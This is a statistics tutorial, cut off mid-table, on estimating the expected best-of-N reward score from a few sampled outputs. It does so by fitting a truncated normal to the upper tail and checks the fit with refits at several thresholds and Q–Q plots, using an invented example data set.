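# Testing whether the top of a reward-score distribution is Gaussian from a small sample of outputs

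## Why the highest scores matter, and what a Gaussian upper tail means

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's output for it, and returns a single number, the score, meant to measure the output's quality. Some reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, while others measure correctness on mathematics or coding problems. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes best-of-N sampling as a widely used way to apply a reward model. The method is to draw N outputs independently for one prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score.

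The highest score varies from one batch of N outputs to the next. Its average over many such batches is the expected best score, V_N. If S₁, …, S_N are the scores of N independent outputs to the same prompt, then

V_N = E[max(S₁, …, S_N)].

V_N rises more and more slowly as N grows, while the compute needed to generate outputs rises in proportion to N. Anyone who knew V_N in advance could decide how large an N is worth the compute, or how to divide a fixed compute budget among several prompts. V_N measures only the reward score, so a high V_N does not guarantee good outputs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, stress that a reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want, and that selecting too hard for high scores can make real quality stall or fall.

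In practice people want to know V_N for a large N but have scored only a few outputs. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate V_N from m scores, where m is much smaller than N. Their experiments used between 20 and 65 scores per starting point for total budgets of 100 to 1,000 outputs. They extrapolate from the small sample by assuming that the top of the score distribution follows a normal (Gaussian) curve.

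### Why the upper tail decides V_N

Let F(x) be the probability that one output scores x or less. The probability that all N outputs score x or less is F(x)^N. With N = 100, the probability that no output scores above the 90th percentile is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one output scores above the 99th percentile. The middle and bottom of the distribution therefore have almost no influence on the highest score in the batch.

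As a rule of thumb, the best of N scores lies near the level that a single output exceeds with probability 1/N. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which studies the failures of best-of-N selection, uses this level in a proof for scores with Gaussian tails, where the maximum falls within any chosen percentage of it with probability approaching one as N grows. So V_100 depends mainly on the top few per cent of scores and V_1000 on the top few tenths of a per cent.

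The average score can therefore mislead. Suppose that, on some prompt, one language model's scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and another's are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first model has the higher expected best score at N = 10 (1.77 versus 1.54), but the lower one at N = 1,000 (2.62 versus 3.24). *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026), a follow-up paper, starts from the mismatch between the usual training objective, which raises the mean score, and best-of-N deployment, which depends on the upper tail.

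Someone with m = 50 scores can estimate V_10 by averaging the highest score over all possible groups of ten among the fifty. V_1000 is harder to estimate because it depends mostly on the top 0.1 per cent of the distribution, and the sample will usually contain no scores from that region. The chance that it contains at least one is only about 5 per cent. Around five of the fifty scores will come from the top tenth.

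Smoothing the data does not help much. Kernel density estimation, a standard smoothing method, places a small bump on every observed score and adds the bumps up. Above the highest observed score, the estimate is only the outer edge of the last bump, whose width the analyst chose. Li and colleagues give this poor extrapolation as a reason for modelling the tail explicitly. Estimating the top thousandth of the distribution from a sample that reaches only the top fiftieth requires some assumption about the tail's shape.

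### The expected maximum of normal draws

If all the scores were normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the forecast would be simple:

V_N = μ + σE(N),

where E(N) is the average maximum of N independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shifting and stretching a normal distribution does the same to its maximum, so one table of E(N) serves every μ and σ. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, gives the example of five draws from a normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. E(5) is 1.163, and the expected maximum is 10 + 2 × 1.163, or 12.33.

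E(N) has no simple closed formula for general N. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compute it numerically from the integral

E(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

taken over the whole real line, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

| N | E(N) | Level exceeded with probability 1/N | √(2 ln N) |
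|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.28 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.33 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.72 | 4.29 |

The shortcut in the last column is popular but inaccurate at these sizes. At N = 10,000 it is too high by 0.44 standard deviations, and DasGupta and colleagues recommend dropping it unless N is "fantastically large". Two other sources can be used to check the table. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives short code for the expected distance between the highest and lowest of N normal draws. By symmetry, half of that distance is E(N), so Cook's value of 5.015 for N = 100 gives 2.51. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 at N = 1,000.

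If scores are Gaussian, each tenfold increase in N raises the expected highest score by less than the one before: 0.97 standard deviations from 10 to 100, 0.73 from 100 to 1,000, and 0.61 from 1,000 to 10,000. Whether the gains shrink, and how fast, depends on the kind of tail.

### Kinds of upper tail

Tails differ in how much further one must go up the score scale to make an outcome ten times rarer.

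In a **normal tail**, the score rises by a smaller step each time exceeding it becomes ten times rarer. For a standard normal, one draw in 10 exceeds 1.28, one in 100 exceeds 2.33, one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, and one in 10,000 exceeds 3.72, so the steps are 1.05, 0.76 and 0.63. Scores have no upper limit, but very high ones become rare extremely fast.

A **truncated normal** is the distribution of a normal variable given that it exceeds a threshold u. Above u, its density is the original normal density scaled up to make the total probability one. Its upper tail therefore falls off at the same rate as the original's.

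In an **exponential tail**, each tenfold drop in probability corresponds to the same increase in score.

In a **power-law tail**, each tenfold drop in probability multiplies the score, measured from a suitable starting point, by a constant factor, so the steps in score grow. A power law is the standard example of a heavy tail, which is one that falls more slowly than any exponential.

A **bounded tail** has an upper limit that no score can exceed. A reward model whose last operation maps its result into the range from 0 to 1 always has a bounded tail.

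Comparing four distributions shows how much depends on the choice of tail. In all four, the top 10 per cent of scores exceed 1.28, by an average of 0.47. A small sample can measure both quantities fairly well, and these are their values for a standard normal. Above 1.28, the first distribution is uniform (the simplest bounded case), the second has a normal tail, the third has an exponential tail, and the fourth follows a power law in which the probability falls with the fourth power of the distance from the power law's starting point.

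| Tail above the threshold | V_100 | V_1000 | V_10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (uniform) | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.23 |
| Normal | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| Exponential | 2.65 | 3.74 | 4.83 |
| Power law (fourth power) | 2.96 | 5.37 | 9.65 |

The normal and exponential forecasts differ by 0.14 standard deviations at N = 100, which few users would notice, but by almost one standard deviation at N = 10,000, where the power-law forecast is far higher than both.

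Extreme-value theory does not remove the need to choose a tail shape. The maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and scaled, can converge to only three types of distribution. The normal case leads to the Gumbel type, as *Sharp large deviation estimates for Gaussian extrema* (2025) recounts, but so does the exponential, as Gwern notes. The theory describes how the maximum scatters around its centre once N is large, but not how fast that centre moves as N grows, and V_N depends on that speed.

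### The Gaussian-tail assumption and its two parts

Li and colleagues choose a tail fraction α, such as 0.2, and define the threshold u as the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, the level that a share α of outputs exceeds. They then assume that there are numbers μ and σ such that, for every score r at or above u,

density of the scores at r = φ(r; μ, σ²),

where the right-hand side is the density of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Below u the distribution may have any shape: skewed, lumpy, with several peaks. The only other requirement is a finite second moment, which keeps the averages well defined. The μ and σ here belong to the curve that matches the tail. They need not be the mean and standard deviation of the actual scores.

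Under this assumption the forecast μ + σE(N) still works for large N, even though most of the scores are not normal. Above u, the real distribution is identical to a full normal distribution with the same μ and σ, so their maxima can differ only when none of the N outputs reaches u, which has probability (1 − α)^N. For α = 0.1, that is 12 per cent at N = 20 and about 0.003 per cent at N = 100. Li and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, with α/2 in place of α because they fit the curve only to the upper half of the assumed tail.

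The assumption combines two claims, and a test of one is not a test of the other.

The *shape part* is that scores above u follow some truncated normal distribution. This fixes the relative heights of the density above u but not its overall height, so the density there is c × φ(r; μ, σ²) for some positive constant c.

The *tail-mass condition* sets c equal to 1. The fitted normal curve must put exactly probability α above the threshold, which is the same as requiring

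u = μ + σΦ⁻¹(1 − α).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding standard normal level. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84, so the threshold u must lie 1.28σ above μ when α = 0.1 and 0.84σ above μ when α = 0.2. This tail-mass condition is strong because it leaves only one free parameter once u is known. The shape condition alone leaves both μ and σ free, and even allows μ to be far below u, where the truncated normal is hard to tell from an exponential.

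The shape part can hold while the tail-mass condition fails. Suppose a language model solves a problem in 20 per cent of its attempts. The scores of the solved attempts are normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and every failed attempt scores below 0. The top 10 per cent of all outputs are then, to within a negligible error, the better half of the solutions, so u = 5. Scores above u follow a truncated normal with μ = 5 and σ = 1. A Q–Q plot of the sorted scores against the values expected at each rank under this truncated normal would be straight apart from sampling noise. But under the tail-mass condition the threshold would be 5 + 1.28 = 6.28, and the actual threshold is 5. The constant c is 0.2, the share of attempts that succeed.

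The mistake also makes the forecast too high. Only about 200 of the 1,000 outputs come from the normal group, so the expected best score is close to 5 + E(200), or 7.75. Someone who took μ = 5 and σ = 1 from the plot would predict V_1000 = 5 + 3.24 = 8.24. The plot can't show this error because it uses only the scores above u, not the share of outputs they make up. Li and colleagues write the tail-mass condition into their fitting formulas, so a fit by their method assumes that the condition holds.

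### What the assumption applies to

A score distribution belongs to one prompt, one generating model with its sampling settings, and one reward model. Changing the prompt or raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random the outputs are) produces a new distribution whose tail may have a different shape, so a good fit on one prompt doesn't establish a good fit on others. In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues assume a Gaussian tail for every prompt and every parameter setting the language model might pass through during training, with the reward model held fixed. They add that another tail model with a few parameters could replace the Gaussian.

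Pooling the scores of many prompts to get a larger sample does not solve this problem. Jacobson and colleagues point out that raw scores from preference-trained reward models are not comparable across prompts, language models or reward models. If each of twenty prompts had a Gaussian tail but its own μ and σ, the top of the pooled scores would come mostly from the few prompts with the highest or widest distributions, and its shape would be weak evidence about any single prompt.

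The reason for the incomparable scores lies in how such reward models learn. The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which in its simplest form gives the probability that people prefer output A to output B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. A lead of 2 points means an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Only the difference enters, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and training has no reason to favour one starting level over another. For the Gaussian-tail assumption this freedom is harmless. Adding a constant moves μ, u and V_N by the same amount and leaves σ alone. Multiplying all scores by a positive number is harmless too, since it only stretches the curve.

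Nonlinear rescaling can change the shape of the tail. Jacobson and colleagues replace each score with the probability that a fresh output to the same prompt would score lower. This makes any continuous distribution of scores uniform between 0 and 1, so the expected best of N scores is N/(N + 1), whatever the original tail looked like. Taking the exponential of normal scores instead produces a heavy tail. Both transformations preserve the order of the outputs, so best-of-N returns the same output as before. Whether the tail is Gaussian therefore depends on the scale of the reward scores as well as on the outputs. The Bradley–Terry formula does not require scores to be Gaussian on that scale, although Aouad and colleagues treat rewards as draws from a normal distribution in their theory.

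A suitable transformation can sometimes make a tail Gaussian, such as taking logarithms of positive scores with a heavy tail. The forecast would then be for the average of the highest logarithm. Exponentiating that forecast underestimates V_N on the original scale, because the average of a logarithm is less than the logarithm of the average.

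## Preparing the scores and fitting a truncated normal

Fitting the curve takes a few lines of code. Most mistakes happen before that, in collecting the scores and deciding which ones count as the tail.

An invented data set will serve as the example here and in later sections. Someone draws 200 outputs to one prompt and scores them with a reward model whose scores have no upper limit. The twenty highest scores are

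21.9, 19.4, 19.1, 18.2, 18.0, 17.9, 17.3, 17.2, 16.8, 16.7, 16.6, 16.2, 16.1, 16.0, 15.9, 15.6, 15.5, 15.4, 15.3, 15.2.

The other 180 scores are 15.1 or lower, so 15.1 is the threshold for the top 10 per cent. The task is to forecast V_1000 and V_10,000. These numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real reward models.

### Collecting the scores

The forecast μ + σE(N) is for N independent outputs from one distribution, so the sample has to come from that same distribution. Each output should be generated independently from the prompt, with the same language model, system prompt, temperature, length limit and other sampling settings as the deployed system. The number of outputs should be fixed in advance, because stopping once a high score appears makes high scores look more common than they are.

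Beam search breaks independence, and so does asking the model to revise its earlier answers. Less obviously, so does sampling outputs that share a beginning. Li and colleagues do this deliberately in their search method, which writes the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of several answers, completes each beginning many times, and fits a separate tail to the completions of each. V_N is then the expected best score among N completions of one beginning. These completions are independent draws for that beginning, but not for the prompt as a whole. If five beginnings are completed forty times each, a tail fitted to all 200 scores would depend heavily on which five beginnings happened to come up.

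Selection can also bias the fit. When the budget is small, Li and colleagues first sample some complete answers and keep the beginnings of the highest-scoring ones. The score that got a beginning selected is too high on average, for the same reason that the best of N scores is higher than a typical score, so it should be left out of the fit for that beginning.

Raw scores are not comparable across prompts, so each prompt needs its own fitted μ and σ. Once these are fitted, an analyst can combine evidence from many prompts.

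### Duplicates, cut-off outputs and rounded scores

Before fitting anything, it helps to sort the scores and read the outputs at the top of the list.

Some outputs may be identical. If a cache or a reused random seed returned the same output twice, the copy is not a new draw and should be removed. But a language model can also produce the same text several times independently, especially at low temperature or when the answer is short. Those repeats belong in the sample, because deleting them would understate how often the model reaches that score. However, a Gaussian tail can't represent them well, because it assigns zero probability to any single value. If the best answer found so far makes up 6 of the 200 outputs, a batch of 100 contains it with probability 95 per cent. V_N then stays near that answer's score until N is large enough to produce a rarer, better one, and a smooth curve fitted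 to the tail will miss this plateau.

Outputs cut off at the length limit often lack a final answer, so a reward model that measures correctness will usually give them lower scores. If the deployed system has the same limit, they belong in the sample with the scores they received. If it allows longer outputs, sampling again with its limit fixes the problem. Deleting the cut-off outputs would also distort the distribution, because it removes long answers.

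Rounding produces tied scores. Many reward models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Scores between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart, and scores between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. Converting the scores to a finer format afterwards does not restore the lost digits, but computing the reward model's last layer in 32-bit precision avoids the coarse spacing.

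Rounding of this size barely affects a fit when the tail is wide. Steps of 0.125 add about 0.125²/12, or 0.0013, to the variance, which is 2.72 for the twenty invented tail scores. In a narrow tail with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same steps would add 13 per cent to the variance. Ties at the threshold can do more harm. Keeping every score at or above the empirical 90th percentile may retain 14 per cent of a heavily tied sample, while the fitting formulas are still based on 10 per cent.

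There are two easy remedies. The first, which Li and colleagues use in their follow-up paper, is to keep a fixed number of top scores and break ties at random. The second is to set the threshold between two possible values. *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (2025) does this with rounded measurements of wall loss in heat-exchanger tubes, trying thresholds only at the edges of the rounding intervals. For bfloat16 scores, one such edge is 16.0625, halfway between 16 and 16.125. The share of scores above that edge then replaces 10 per cent in the formulas.

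### How much of the sample to call the tail

A large tail fraction α gives the fit more scores, but some may come from the body of the distribution, which need not be normal. A small α avoids the body but leaves very few scores. Scarrott and MacDonald (2012), in *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the choice of threshold as this trade-off between bias and variance.

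The bias can be large on problems with right and wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models the scores of correct and wrong answers as normal distributions with different means and standard deviations. If 15 per cent of outputs are correct and score well above the rest, a threshold that keeps the top 30 per cent keeps as many wrong answers as correct ones, and no single normal curve fits both groups.

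To limit variance, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) suggests a minimum of about 20 scores above the threshold. This advice is for the generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of tails, but a truncated normal with both parameters free is no easier to fit. In the invented data, the top 10 per cent of 200 outputs just meets this minimum. Published applications to reward scores use fewer. In their search experiments, Li and colleagues fit the top tenth of samples of 20 to 65 scores, or about two to seven scores per fit. The training method in their follow-up paper normally uses 16 scores out of 64.

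Scarrott and MacDonald list simple formulas for the number of scores to keep. For a sample of n = 200, the square root of n gives 14 and n^(2/3)/ln(ln n) gives about 21. These formulas are reasonable only as a starting point, and Scarrott and MacDonald could not trace a formal derivation of the square-root rule.

Both reviews object to fixed shares such as "the top 10 per cent". The generalized Pareto curve is an approximation that improves as the threshold rises, so a larger sample should use a smaller share of its scores. The objection wouldn't apply to the normal curve if it were exact above a fixed quantile, as the Gaussian-tail assumption holds, but hardly anyone would expect that in practice. If the normal curve only fits better at higher thresholds, someone with 5,000 outputs is better off fitting the top 2 per cent, which is still 100 scores, than the top 20 per cent.

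### The mean and variance of a truncated normal

The fitting formulas come from the mean and variance of a normal variable that exceeds a threshold. For a standard normal draw Z above a level z, the density is φ(x)/(1 − Φ(z)). The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so

∫ x φ(x) dx = φ(z),

where the integral runs from z upwards. Dividing by 1 − Φ(z) gives the mean of Z above z:

λ(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)).

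This quantity is the inverse Mills ratio. Integrating x²φ(x) by parts over the same range gives zφ(z) + 1 − Φ(z), so the average of Z² above z is 1 + zλ(z). Subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance, which Li and colleagues write as

δ(z) = 1 + zλ(z) − λ(z)².

A score from the full normal curve is μ + σZ. With z = (u − μ)/σ, the scores above u therefore have

mean = μ + σλ(z) and variance = σ²δ(z).

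Here μ is the mean of the curve before truncation. *Modeling Variables with a Detection Limit using a Truncated Normal Distribution* (2019) stresses the distinction between this mean and the mean after truncation.

The tail-mass condition makes z a known number. If the fit uses the top share p of the scores, then z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), and λ and δ follow from a table of the normal distribution. Only μ and σ remain unknown, and there are two equations for them. Combining these equations with the forecast μ + σE(N) gives a shorter formula, which Li and colleagues use in their follow-up paper:

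V_N ≈ tail mean + k × tail standard deviation, with k = (E(N) − λ)/√δ.

| Share fitted, p | z | λ | √δ | k for N = 1,000 | k for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.674 | 1.271 | 0.492 | 4.01 | 5.25 |
| 20% | 0.842 | 1.400 | 0.468 | 3.94 | 5.24 |
| 10% | 1.282 | 1.755 | 0.411 | 3.61 | 5.10 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 2.063 | 0.372 | 3.17 | 4.81 |

The forecast is so sensitive to the spread of the tail because k multiplies any error in the tail standard deviation. When the tail is the top tenth of scores, an error of 0.1 in that standard deviation changes the forecast of V_1000 by 0.36 and that of V_10,000 by 0.51.

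### Algorithm 1 of Li, Qian and Mou

The procedure that Li and colleagues call Algorithm 1 solves the two equations for μ and σ. In their notation the top share α of the distribution is Gaussian, but the fit uses only the top α/2:

1. Find the (1 − α/2) quantile of the m scores.
2. Keep the scores at or above it.
3. Compute the mean and variance of these tail scores.
4. Set z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2). Divide the tail standard deviation by √δ(z) to get σ, then subtract σλ(z) from the tail mean to get μ.
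5. Forecast V_N as μ + σE(N).

Fitting only the upper half of the assumed tail leaves a margin for error in the threshold. The quantile in step 1 is estimated from a sample, so it may be lower than the true one, and a fit to the whole assumed tail would then include scores from the body. With α = 0.2, the true thresholds for the top 20 and top 10 per cent are 0.44σ apart, so the empirical threshold can be too low by that much before the fit includes non-Gaussian scores. The disadvantage is that half the tail data goes unused.

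The follow-up paper keeps the margin but defines α differently, so the two papers' values of α are not directly comparable. In the follow-up, α is the share of scores used in the fit, and 2α is the share that must be Gaussian. Its usual setting of α = 0.25 therefore requires the whole upper half of the scores to follow a normal curve, which is a much stronger requirement than the word "tail" suggests. Under the tail-mass condition, μ is then the median score.

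When the tail sample is small, σ also depends noticeably on whether the variance in step 3 divides by the number of tail scores or by one less. The follow-up paper divides by the number of tail scores. The choice changes σ by under 3 per cent with twenty tail scores, but by 41 per cent with two. The paper also sets a minimum for the tail standard deviation, which prevents division by zero in its training formula when the top scores are all equal.

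### Why the shape of the body hardly matters

Step 5 treats all the scores as normal, which matters only when none of the N outputs reaches u. A short calculation bounds the resulting error. Let F be the true distribution function of the scores and G that of the full normal curve with the same μ and σ. For N draws, the distribution functions of the highest score are F(r)^N and G(r)^N, and the difference between the two averages is the area between them:

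V_N − (μ + σE(N)) = ∫ [G(r)^N − F(r)^N] dr.

If the top share α is Gaussian, F and G coincide above u and that part of the integral is zero. Below u, neither function exceeds 1 − α. So F(r)^N is at most (1 − α)^(N−1) × F(r), and the same holds for G. The error is therefore at most

(1 − α)^(N−1) × ∫ [F(r) + G(r)] dr,

with the integral taken over scores below u. The area under F there equals the average distance by which a score falls short of u, counting scores above u as zero. The finite second moment in the assumption guarantees that this average is finite.

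For a normal curve with α = 0.1, the average shortfall is 1.33σ. If the real scores have a slightly longer lower side, with an average shortfall of 1.5σ, the bound is 0.38σ at N = 20, 0.016σ at N = 50, and less than 0.0001σ at N = 100. At the values of N people would extrapolate to, the body adds almost nothing to the error, provided the tail is normal above u. The remaining error comes from estimating μ and σ from few scores.

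### Fitting the invented data

To apply Algorithm 1 with α = 0.2, assume that the top 20 per cent of the distribution is Gaussian and fit the top 10 per cent, which is the twenty scores listed above. They add up to 340.3, so the tail mean is 17.015. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 54.41. Dividing by 20 gives a variance of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.65. Then

σ = 1.649 / 0.4113 = 4.01,

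μ = 17.015 − 4.01 × 1.755 = 9.98,

V_1000 = 9.98 + 4.01 × 3.241 = 23.0,

V_10,000 = 9.98 + 4.01 × 3.852 = 25.4.

The highest of the 200 scores is 21.9. On average, the best of 1,000 outputs is forecast to beat it by about one point, and the best of 10,000 by about three and a half. Dividing by 19 instead of 20 when computing the variance would raise V_1000 to 23.1.

Algorithm 1 does not use the threshold's value after step 2, but that value allows a quick check of the tail-mass condition. If the fitted curve is right, its 90th percentile, μ + 1.28σ, should be close to the observed threshold. Here the percentile is 15.12 and the threshold is 15.1.

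That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example, where a fifth of attempts succeed and the tail-mass condition is false, Algorithm 1 would return μ = 3.23 and σ = 1.47 with unlimited data. These values put the top-tenth level at 5.10, while the true threshold is 5, and a sample of ordinary size would not reveal a gap that small. The forecast of V_1000 would be 7.98, while the true value is about 7.75. This is closer than the earlier forecast of 8.24, which ignored the share of failures, because fixing the mass above the threshold limits the error even when the fitted curve is wrong.

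The forecast in the invented example depends heavily on one output. Without the score of 21.9, the tail mean falls to 16.76 and the tail standard deviation to 1.24. With z still at 1.28, the fit gives σ = 3.02 and μ = 11.46, and V_1000 drops from 23.0 to 21.2, which is below the deleted score. Another sample of 200 outputs could easily have lacked a score that high, so repeating the fit without the top score is a quick way to see how much the forecast depends on it. This is only a check, since nothing justifies deleting a valid score from a real fit.

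### Maximum likelihood as an alternative

Maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable. For a truncated normal, the threshold is usually held fixed and both μ and σ are estimated, without the tail-mass condition. *Modeling Variables with a Detection Limit* notes that these estimates have no closed formula. It credits Cohen with an iterative solution in 1950 and Amemiya with a proof in 1973 that the estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows.

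*The Singly Truncated Normal Distribution* (del Castillo, 1994) shows that the maximum-likelihood equations amount to matching the mean and variance of the excesses, the amounts by which the scores exceed u. Algorithm 1 also matches two moments, but it obtains z from the share of scores in the tail, while the free fit has to estimate z from the shape of the tail.

All the information about z is in one ratio, the standard deviation of the excesses divided by their mean. For a truncated normal, this ratio is √δ(z)/(λ(z) − z). It equals 0.76 when the threshold is at the centre of the curve (z = 0) and 0.87 when the threshold cuts off the top tenth. It approaches 1 as z grows and the truncated normal approaches an exponential. Because the ratio changes slowly with z, a small error in the ratio produces a large error in z.

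In the invented data, the mean excess over 15.1 is 1.915 and the ratio is 0.861. The solution is z = 1.17, σ = 3.88 and μ = 10.57. The fitted normal has 12.2 per cent of its probability above the threshold, but only 10 per cent of the outputs are above it. A forecast has to correct for this difference by treating the tail of 1,000 outputs as the tail of about 1,000 × 10/12.2 = 822 draws from the fitted curve. This gives V_1000 = μ + σE(822) = 22.9.

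Removing the top score lowers the ratio to 0.749 and gives a very different free fit, with μ = 15.2 (slightly above the threshold u), σ = 2.03, and 52 per cent of the probability above u. The forecast changes less than the parameters because the lower σ partly offsets the higher μ, but V_1000 still falls to 20.7.

Del Castillo proves that the equations for the free fit have exactly one solution when the ratio is below 1 and none when it is 1 or more, in which case the best-fitting member of the family is an exponential. Del Castillo also simulated 5,000 exponential samples at each of several sizes. The ratio was above 1 in about 25 per cent of samples of ten, 32 per cent of samples of twenty and 36 per cent of samples of fifty. So with twenty scores from an exponential tail, the free fit still returns a finite μ and σ about two times in three, which makes a successful fit weak evidence that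 the tail is Gaussian.

Maximum likelihood can also include the tail-mass condition, and the fit then becomes easier. With μ = u − zσ and z known, the curve's probability above u is the same for every σ. If ȳ is the mean excess and q the mean squared excess, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives σ² − zȳσ − q = 0, and hence

σ = [zȳ + √(z²ȳ² + 4q)] / 2.

For the invented data, ȳ = 1.915 and q = 6.39, so σ = 4.04 and μ = 9.93. This version treats the observed threshold as the exact 90th percentile, which it is not, but it uses the mean of the excesses as well as their spread, so a single extreme score affects it less.

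| Fit to the invented data | μ | σ | V_1000 | V_1000 without the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 9.98 | 4.01 | 23.0 | 21.2 |
| Maximum likelihood with the tail-mass condition | 9.93 | 4.04 | 23.0 | 21.7 |
| Maximum likelihood, both parameters free | 10.57 | 3.88 | 22.9 | 20.7 |

With all twenty scores, the three forecasts agree to within 0.1, so the choice of method matters far less here than whether the sample includes the score of 21.9. For routine forecasting, a fit with the tail-mass condition is the better default, because the share of scores above the threshold is known and there is no need to estimate z again from the shape of twenty points. The free fit is more useful as a diagnostic. If it puts 50 per cent of its probability above a threshold that only 10 per cent of outputs exceed, either the sample is too small to determine the shape or the tail-mass condition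 fails.

Regression is another way to fit the curve. Borchert, Michael and Saunders (2026), in *Estimation of Parameters of the Truncated Normal Distribution with Unknown Bounds*, treat the observed values as one stretch of a larger sorted sample from the full normal distribution. They regress the observed values on the standard normal values typical of those ranks, so that the intercept estimates μ and the slope estimates σ. Their algorithm must also estimate how many values are missing. With reward scores we already know that 180 are missing, because the twenty tail scores are ranks 181 to 200 in a sample of 200.

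### Refitting at several thresholds

If the scores above u follow a normal curve, so do the scores above any higher threshold, with the same μ and σ. Refitting at a series of thresholds should therefore give roughly constant estimates. The usual procedure is to start with a low threshold, raise it in steps, and use the lowest one from which the estimates hold steady. With a full sample, the first fit would use the top 30 or 40 per cent. The invented data list only the top tenth, so the refits below start there and move to higher thresholds, using Algorithm 1 with z set for each share. The last column shows each fit repeated without the score of 21.9, with z unchanged.

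| Scores fitted | Share of sample | μ | σ | V_1000 | V_1000 without the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 10% | 9.98 | 4.01 | 23.0 | 21.2 |
| Top 15 | 7.5% | 10.02 | 3.99 | 23.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 10 | 5% | 10.00 | 4.00 | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| Top 5 | 2.5% | 9.78 | 4.08 | 23.0 | 20.2 |

The agreement across the first three columns of results (μ, σ and V_1000) is weak evidence for a Gaussian tail, even though the top five scores give the same forecast as the top twenty. The four fits are not independent, because they all include the score of 21.9 and each smaller set of scores lies inside the larger ones. Belzile and Davison make the general point that estimates from nearby thresholds are strongly correlated. Without the top score, the forecast (last column) drifts downwards as the threshold rises, and σ shrinks from 3.02 to 1.72.

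Larger samples do not always determine the tail's shape either. Scarrott and MacDonald fit the generalized Pareto family, whose shape parameter is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law, to daily rainfall in Fort Collins, Colorado. A threshold of 0.395 inches leaves more than 1,000 observations and gives a shape of 0.21, a heavy tail. A threshold of 1.2 inches leaves 138 observations and gives 0.003, practically exponential. The usual plots could justify either threshold, yet the two fits extrapolate very differently.

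Stability plots can mislead even when a true threshold exists. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) shows these plots for simulated data with a known threshold. The stable region was hard to identify, especially in the smallest sample, because uncertainty grew at higher thresholds. The reading also depended on which thresholds the analyst tried.

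For best-of-N forecasts, it makes sense to track V_N across thresholds as well as μ and σ. Errors in μ and σ tend to offset each other, so the forecast can stay stable while both estimates change. Belzile and Davison saw something similar in summer rainfall from Padua, where the estimated shape varied with the threshold but the estimated 100-year rainfall level stayed roughly constant. If V_N changes materially between two defensible thresholds, the forecast should be a range that includes both values. It also makes sense to compare a refit without the top score, because removing that one output from the invented data changed the forecast more than any change of threshold did.

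## Drawing and reading a Q–Q plot against a truncated normal

A Q–Q plot compares each tail score with the fitted curve so that, unlike estimates such as μ and σ, it can show where the fit goes wrong.

### Constructing the plot

Start from the k tail scores, the threshold u and the fitted μ and σ.

1. Sort the tail scores from highest to lowest and number them i = 1, …, k.
2. Give the i-th highest score the upper-tail share p = (i − ½)/k, roughly the fraction of tail scores that should lie above it.
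3. Put the threshold on the standard scale, z_u = (u − μ)/σ, and compute q = Φ⁻¹(1 − p(1 − Φ(z_u))).
4. Predict the score at that rank as μ + σq.
5. Plot the observed scores (vertical axis) against the predicted ones (horizontal axis) and add the line on which the two are equal.

The formula in step 3 follows from the truncation. A standard normal draw exceeds z_u with probability 1 − Φ(z_u), so if a share p of the draws above z_u exceed some higher level, a share p(1 − Φ(z_u)) of all draws exceed it. *Normal Probability Plot*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, points out that the same method works for any distribution whose quantiles a computer can calculate.

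For the invented data, Algorithm 1 gave μ = 9.98 and σ = 4.01, with z_u fixed at 1.28, so 1 − Φ(z_u) = 0.1. The highest of the twenty scores has p = 0.025. Multiplying this by 0.1 gives an upper-tail probability of 0.0025, which corresponds to a standard normal level of 2.81. The predicted score is therefore 9.98 + 4.01 × 2.81, or 21.2.

| Rank | Observed | Predicted | Rank | Observed | Predicted |
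|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 21.2 | 11 | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 13 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 14 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 15 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
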